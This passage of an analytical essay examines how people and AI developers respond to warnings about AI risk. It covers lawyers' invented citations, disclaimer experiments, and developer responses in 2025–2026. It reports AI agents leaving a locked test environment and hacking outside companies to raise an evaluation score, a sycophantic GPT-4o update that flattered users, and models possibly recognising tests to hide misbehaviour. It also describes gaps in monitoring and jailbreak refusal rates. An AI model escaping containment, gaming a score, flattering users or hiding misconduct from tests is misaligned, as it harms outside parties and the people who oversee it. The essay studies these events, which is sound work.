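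But Rajan did have his citations checked, and the Flycatcher lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review. Both may have known that chatbots make mistakes and still believed that these particular briefs were fine. That would be an information deficit, although a narrower one than most warnings address. Such lawyers need to be told that checking one chatbot's work with another isn't reliable, and that even AI tools sold for legal research produce fabricated material. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind.

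Counting repeat offenders also doesn't measure how often warnings fail. A lawyer who starts checking every citation after a fine has no reason to appear in the database again, and judges probably look harder at briefs from lawyers they have already fined. To measure the effect of a fine, researchers would have to compare fined lawyers with similar lawyers who also use chatbots but haven't been fined.

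In a law firm, the person who receives a warning may not be the person who writes the next brief. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Gordon Rees, a large firm, told a judge it had adopted a policy on checking citations. Opposing lawyers in another case have since accused it of citing invented material again. If the accusation is true, the firm may have accepted the risk, or its new policy may not have reached everyone.

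### Disclaimers on chatbots

Many AI tools carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images with advice from an AI. The trial tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of the words the AI was less certain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three made people rely on wrong answers less often in at least some versions of the experiment. But they generally didn't make people any better at telling when to rely on the AI, and some participants became more confident after poor decisions.

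It makes sense that the disclaimer failed, because the same notice appears on right and wrong answers. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and a user accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers without checking. She accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a disclaimer makes her more suspicious of every answer and she accepts only 70%, those numbers fall to 56 and 14. She avoids four mistakes but doubts 16 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if the mistakes are serious or checking takes little effort.

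More specific warnings can help. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. In tasks with a time limit, these students were significantly more likely to check its summaries, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked its maths. Some students said they already trusted AI to do maths, and some said they had run out of time. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that competing pressures and trust in the AI had overridden the warning.

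A general warning may be enough when the danger is deliberate persuasion rather than scattered mistakes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some people to see a warning before they talked to a chatbot meant to change their beliefs. As the title suggests, the warning offered some protection. The whole conversation was an attempt to persuade, so a warned user didn't have to work out which parts to distrust.

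People may stop noticing a warning that they see every day, which psychologists call habituation. If a chatbot's answers are right 95% of the time, someone who ignores its disclaimer still gets a correct answer 19 times out of 20. The chatbot may seem even more reliable to her than that, since people who don't check answers rarely discover the mistakes. Disclaimers on AI tools could plausibly lose their effect this way, but this remains a conjecture. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small survey experiment on disclaimers in high-stakes decisions, leaves habituation for future research and didn't measure whether its 52 participants had read the disclaimers. Repetition also doesn't always weaken a warning. In Dusetzina's review, repeated FDA warnings tended to have larger effects, though these effects took longer to appear.

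### Managers, officers and officials

Managers can decide whether a whole team uses AI. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain and randomly showed each of them one of three two-minute videos. One presented evidence that AI makes workers more productive, another presented evidence that it displaces them, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

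The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the average of the neutral group. In terms of the two-by-two table, this video appears to have corrected an information deficit. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought AI was useful.

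Managers who learned that AI displaces workers planned to use less AI, but they also planned to employ fewer people, which few who worry about jobs would want. The effect on staffing was smaller, at 0.2 standard deviations, and Merritt and colleagues couldn't explain it with the beliefs they had measured. They also recorded only what managers said immediately after watching a video, so some managers may have later bought the software anyway.

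Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for longer. He gave randomly chosen firms information about how much AI raises productivity and how many firms in their industry used it. They became more optimistic about AI, and a year later they were more likely to have adopted it if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. So information can change what organisations do with AI if it reaches someone with that authority. But this information was about benefits, and a firm may respond less readily to information that would cost it money to act on.

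Telling managers about new laws may also affect how they think about harm. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to see various proposed AI regulations, which made them take ethical issues more seriously. So if a company becomes more cautious after a new law, fear of fines might not be the only reason.

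*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, received something closer to a safety warning. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then got advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each adviser was randomly described as either extensively tested or still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

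The description made almost no difference to 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may have taught the cadets to pay attention to testing. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right compared with the public's 52%. The public had also answered three years earlier, and no lives depended on either group's answers.

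Warnings can also make soldiers too suspicious of a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. This happened without any warning against the system, but a warning that encouraged crews to distrust it in general would make such mistakes more likely.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI systems with randomly varied features. They trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. These results suggest which facts officers would want in a warning. Because the survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, it does not show whether a warning would stop them from using a system.

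No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned civilian officials to receive warnings about the risks of an AI system and then recorded whether they bought or used the system. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of officials' opinions. The experiments with managers and officers didn't give participants evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe.

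A talk at Harvard did give its audience such evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The people who knew least changed their minds most, which may be why the audience shifted more in one evening than the forecasters described earlier did in eight weeks of argument. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the survey measured only opinions.

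### When a warning is likely to work

There is fairly good evidence that a warning works better when it identifies a specific hazard. The students checked summaries after a warning about summaries, and doctors prescribed much less of particular drugs after warnings about those drugs. In the earlier study of chemical workers, each label also named one substance. But specificity isn't enough, since some lawyers cited more invented cases after a judge's specific warning to stop.

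To act on a warning, people also need an alternative. Sheeran and colleagues' analysis directly supports this, since effects were larger when people believed that an action would work and was within their power. Lawyers can always read the cases, but they may not have time. For an AI developer, the alternative might be a delay that its rivals also accept. No experiment has tested whether developers would give warnings more attention if they had that option.

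Warnings about AI may work better when they come from someone the decision-maker trusts, but this is mostly conjecture. None of the experiments with AI users, managers or officers compared the same warning from different people. The cadets responded to a claim about testing without learning who had done the tests, and repeat offenders ignored judges, who had both expertise and the power to punish them.

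Some evidence suggests that warnings work better when the person who receives them stands to lose something by ignoring them. Scientific American describes experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which participants deferred to faulty AI less often when they got cash for correct answers and feedback on each one, though this didn't stop the problem completely. A personal loss isn't always necessary, because the managers became less keen on AI after learning about harm to workers, though some may have feared for their own jobs.

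Checks by courts could matter more than larger penalties. For the lawyer who would save $600 by not checking, a $3,000 penalty is a deterrent only if she expects judges to catch at least one fake citation in five. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson discuss software that would look up citations for the courts. If it caught nearly every invented case, even a $700 fine would make checking worthwhile for her, though nobody has yet tested whether such software would change what lawyers do. A rule that only requires lawyers to sign a certificate lets a careless lawyer sign without reading anything.

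Software that looks up citations would also miss a brief that cites real cases for things they don't say, so a lawyer who relied on it could still mislead the court. In a ruling quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a federal appeals court said that it isn't enough for lawyers to confirm that the cases exist and are roughly on topic, and that they "must also read and reason".

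## What AI developers did after warnings about their own systems

AI developers can watch their own systems misbehave, which is a more direct warning than a disclaimer or a judge's order. A warning shot is an early, limited AI failure that gives evidence of a larger danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such warnings in 2026, and OpenAI had a milder one in April 2025. Researchers had been arguing since at least 2021 about how people would respond to warning shots.

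### Predictions about warning shots

Carlsmith's examples include an AI system that lies to people, breaks out of a contained environment or takes resources without permission. He thinks such failures should worry everyone, and that it is better if they come early, while systems are weak and people have time to learn from them. But he also gives reasons not to rely on early failures.

A developer may recognise a problem but be unable to solve it, or may correct the behaviour it saw without fixing the cause. More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so visible failures may become rarer even if systems are no safer. Developers may then conclude that earlier systems misbehaved only because they weren't clever enough. Even if everyone understands the problem, some developers will carry on because they judge the risk to be lower than others do or are willing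 to accept more of it. This puts pressure on careful developers to follow them.

Carlsmith compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and scientists started to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. He accepts that harm from AI might come faster and be easier to trace to whoever caused it.

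In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares predicts that civilisation will squander any warning shot it gets. He calls COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bets that governments won't even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, while far richer interests defend AI. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) returns to the pandemic example.

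Soares also expects large warning shots to be rare, because an AI system that can do a trillion dollars of damage can probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Carlsmith replied that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had a large effect on nuclear power. He could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's data centres if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change things but doubted it would happen.

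Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how developers would react to warning signs. Soares imagined a company that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everybody and retrains it until the plans stop appearing, despite warnings that this only hides the problem. Carlsmith thought that the head of an AI company who literally saw such plans would react much more strongly, but he was less sure about subtler signs.

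Others were more hopeful. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, expected that if progress is gradual, people would notice the problem well before a catastrophe and presumably stop building systems that keep failing. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, imagined a frightening failure that people manage to stop. Governments would then temporarily ban such systems, and researchers would use narrower AI to work out how to make them safe. Carlsmith answered that a worldwide ban on a profitable industry would be hard to achieve.

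Most of these predictions are about disasters far larger than anything that happened in 2025 or 2026, so the record can't show whether they are right. It is better evidence of what a developer does when its own staff or tests find a problem.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

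OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched a model update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during this testing. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI had research projects on related problems, but none of that research had become part of the launch process.

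OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI now says the launch was the wrong decision. Its account describes an information deficit in which the company received the warning but gave it too little weight. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. If users like 80% of sound updates but only 40% of faulty ones, a good A/B test result lowers that chance to about 14%. But people enjoy flattery, so they may like a sycophantic update at least as much as a sound one, in which case the chance of a fault is still at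 least 25% after a good result. A company that launches only when the chance is below 20% would therefore launch under the first assumption but not the second.

OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measured such ratings among other things. OpenAI therefore judged the model partly by the kind of user approval it had trained the model to win.

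The decision also fits the other accounts. Users who like a product use it more, so OpenAI may have accepted a risk for commercial gain. It wrote its explanation a week after the launch, when an honest mistake was the least damaging thing to admit. The quick withdrawal doesn't show whether the launch was a mistake or an accepted risk, because the old version was ready and easy to restore. There is also some sign of filtering, since OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches.

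OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. Investigators can check later launches against this promise, as they could with the written commitments suggested earlier.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

AI developers sometimes withdraw promises about how they will respond to future warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities got too far ahead of the company, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

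Missing information doesn't explain this change well, because Anthropic's leaders kept warning about the danger, and on 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Competition explains the new condition much better, since a company well ahead of its rivals can stop for a while without losing its place, unlike one that is level with them.

But a company that simply accepted the risk would also like the new condition. The leading developers are usually close together, so each can nearly always say that its lead isn't significant. If two evenly matched rivals both adopt this policy, neither has to stop, however dangerous their systems become. A company that wanted to stop but feared its rivals could instead promise to pause whenever they verifiably paused.

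### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test and that the companies were Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

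OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, which was its staff's use of the best models and its largest training runs. It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the safeguards already on its public products would probably have prevented the incident, but OpenAI hadn't applied them to this test.

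OpenAI may have underestimated the danger of an internal test, as Decision-maker One would. It may also have decided that monitoring the test cost too much. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Suppose this comes to $20 million, and a breach would cost the developer $200 million and society as a whole, including the developer, $1 billion. Monitoring is then worthwhile for the developer only if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than ten percentage points, but it is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance by more than two. A well-informed developer could therefore leave a test unmonitored when everyone else would want it monitored.

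After the incident OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time.

| What OpenAI paused | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the runs one by one |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
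| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted AI development over safety concerns. The company also expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system flags a likely serious breach, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

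OpenAI put time and computing power into these steps, so Soares was too pessimistic if he expected developers to do nothing. But the largest run restarted only 38 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The public reaction was closer to what he predicted. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* called the incident a warning shot and complained that newspapers had mostly covered it in brief, routine articles.

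Anthropic discovered Claude's hacking of outside organisations by reviewing its own past evaluation runs, which is evidence against wilful ignorance, at least by that stage. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already dropped its general pledge to pause, so the pledge can't explain this decision. Anthropic later delayed training its latest model, as WPXI reported, and introduced the 14-day wait described earlier.

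### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next warning came from its own tests of a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

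On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Astra having reached the critical level of cyber capability. It slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. Axios quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

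On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were now good enough to release Astra, which it did two days later. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. More people who defend computer systems would get access later.

Restricting a release can lower the risk while keeping most of the gain. Suppose a full release would gain 10 if all went well but had a 20% chance of losing 90, for an expected value of −10. If a restricted release would gain 8 and had only a 5% chance of the same loss, its expected value would be about +3. Even a decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would then go ahead, so a restricted release after a Critical rating doesn't by itself show that OpenAI accepted a danger to others.

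The argument depends on how much the safeguards lower the risk. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has further defences, such as software that looks for misuse and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the overall risk should be lower.

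OpenAI also built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that imitated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra is safe. A model that attacked 3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may be better at recognising a test. Carlsmith predicted this difficulty when he wrote that visible failures would become rarer as systems became more capable.

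OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expressed doubts three days after OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports his view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He may have thought Astra was safe enough and worried about its successors. Even so, it is hard to argue that OpenAI released Astra because no senior staff had heard about the danger.

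Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had launched a model despite its testers' doubts in April 2025, so it may have become less willing to accept risk since then. But the 2026 warning was also more serious, because tests had found a specific failure in a model that could do much more damage, whereas in 2025 a few testers had a vague feeling about a chatbot's manner. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the extra revenue that a better model would have earned.

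### New beliefs or higher costs

After an incident, a developer knows more about its systems, but it also has more to lose from another failure. Customers may leave, victims may sue and politicians may start discussing new laws. Either the added knowledge or the greater risk of loss could explain the pauses of 2026.

The two causes can also work together. Suppose a developer stands to gain 10 or lose 90, so it deploys only if it thinks the risk is below 10%, and it estimates the risk at 5%. An incident raises that estimate to 8%, and the publicity raises the possible loss to 140, which lowers the threshold to about 6.7%. The developer now holds back, but it would still have deployed if only the estimate or only the possible loss had changed. In a case like this, it makes little sense to ask whether the information or the publicity changed the decision.

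OpenAI's explanations don't make its main reason for the new safeguards clear either. On 18 August it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, though it said the incident had underlined their urgency. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters the same day that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another such incident. The company's post named both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. These statements are compatible, since a company can respond to one incident by preparing for others.

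Sam Altman has said that the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. He had been warning about dangerous AI since 2015, so he already knew that AI could cause harm. His remark fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that executives can talk about a danger for years without quite expecting it, but it would also make sense if he had just learned how embarrassing a breach could be.

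Comparing what developers did before and after outsiders knew about a problem is one way to tell whether they acted on their own view of the risk or in response to publicity. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o when only its staff knew about the testers' doubts, and withdrew it after the public had used it. The withdrawal looks like a response to publicity, but the launch also gave OpenAI much better evidence, because it could see how the model behaved with hundreds of millions of people.

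OpenAI decided to slow down with Astra before the public knew about the test results, and it shelved GPT-6.1 although outsiders hadn't seen the model's failures. These decisions are better evidence of concern about the risk itself. The first pause after the Hugging Face incident is harder to classify because OpenAI says only that it came immediately after the incident, not whether it came before the disclosure on 21 July.

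Even when executives make a decision in secret, they can be responding to publicity they expect. If they see an 80% chance that a failure will become public, and the publicity would cost the company 50, their expected loss is 40. OpenAI couldn't have expected an attack on other companies to stay secret for long. It had also publicly promised to slow down if a model reached the Critical level, so carrying on would have risked a scandal over a broken promise as well as an unsafe model.

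The most informative steps would be those a company took when it had little reason to think anyone would find out. Outsiders rarely learn about these, but evaluators working inside the company could record them, along with the warnings that led to no change.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Axios, the signatories ask the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

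Some signatories gave stronger warnings. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an AI that rapidly improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao warned that governments could tolerate catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind, and drew a parallel with the Manhattan Project.

The letter is evidence that people inside these companies have heard about the danger. It is weaker evidence about the people who decide on launches, because an engineer's signature doesn't show what her chief executive believes. If developers are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, the letter might also help build that trust by showing that many of their rivals' staff would like to slow down.

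Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt, described earlier, fit several explanations for deploying hazardous systems. His worry about authoritarian states is about competition, while the benefits he expects could justify accepting a risk on everyone's behalf. A critic who thinks safe AI is impossible would attribute his belief in it to missing information. The independent evaluators he proposes would make it harder for staff to filter bad news or for executives to avoid it.

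On 29 September several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it that month as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could give executives information they lack, and could make it harder for others to avoid that information. But a company that knows the risk and accepts it can still deploy after reading the auditor's report. A voluntary agreement also does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals, since they can break it without a legal penalty.

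### A trap or an excuse

The signatories say they understand the danger but competition keeps them from stopping. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. A company that slowed down alone could lose customers, staff and influence over how others build AI. The American government has also refused to help. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China wouldn't pause, and said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

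Other people suspect that competition is an excuse. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused both his former company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On this view, executives accept the risk because they want money or glory, and calling for a slowdown that will never happen lets them look responsible without giving anything up.

The calls for a joint slowdown don't show which of these readings is right, because an executive who would lose from a slowdown can still gain by calling for one. Suppose a slowdown would leave her 20 units worse off, and calling for it gives her a reputational benefit of 1 unit. She gains by calling for it as long as she thinks her call has less than a 5% chance of bringing it about. An executive who would gain 20 units from a slowdown would call for it whatever the chance. After Bessent's refusal, both would probably say the same thing.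 Their behaviour would differ only if a slowdown became likely, because the insincere executive would then have to start working against it.

Developers' lobbying is more informative than their speeches. Alex Bores, a New York politician and critic of the AI industry, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If a rule applies to all of a company's rivals, the company can't easily blame competition for opposing it. OpenAI's opposition could have innocent explanations, since a state law wouldn't bind Chinese developers and a particular bill could be badly written. It would help to know whether OpenAI proposed a better version, and whether it supported any rule that would have burdened it as much as its rivals.

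Investigators could also look at safety measures that have little effect on the race. Publishing a report on a serious incident embarrasses a developer somewhat but hardly slows it down. In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company didn't yet have a formal policy on publicly reporting serious incidents and that it wasn't alone. He wanted one, and OpenAI said it was working on it. Competition is a weak explanation for the lack of a policy. By contrast, OpenAI pays for its new monitoring whether or not its rivals do the same, which suggests that it will take some safety measures despite competition.

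The pauses count against the strongest version of the competition account, in which no developer can ever stop alone. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, and delayed its largest run for longer, without any agreement that others would stop too. But a short pause may reduce a company's lead only slightly, so these pauses don't show that OpenAI could stop for a year without falling behind.

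A better test would be whether a developer slows down when it can verify that a rival has, as it would in a stag hunt, or uses the chance to get ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026, but this was not a clear test because each was dealing with its own security failures and neither could reliably check what the other had stopped. The next pause could be much more informative if inspectors had access to both companies' training records.

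Investigators could also compare executives' public statements with their private writing. Suppose board minutes from early 2026 contained a plan to slow down if two named rivals agreed, with an estimate of what it would cost. Those minutes would be much better evidence that competition kept the company from slowing down than a letter it had helped to word. If the minutes instead showed the same executives worrying that a joint slowdown might actually happen, they would be equally good evidence that the company was using competition as an excuse.
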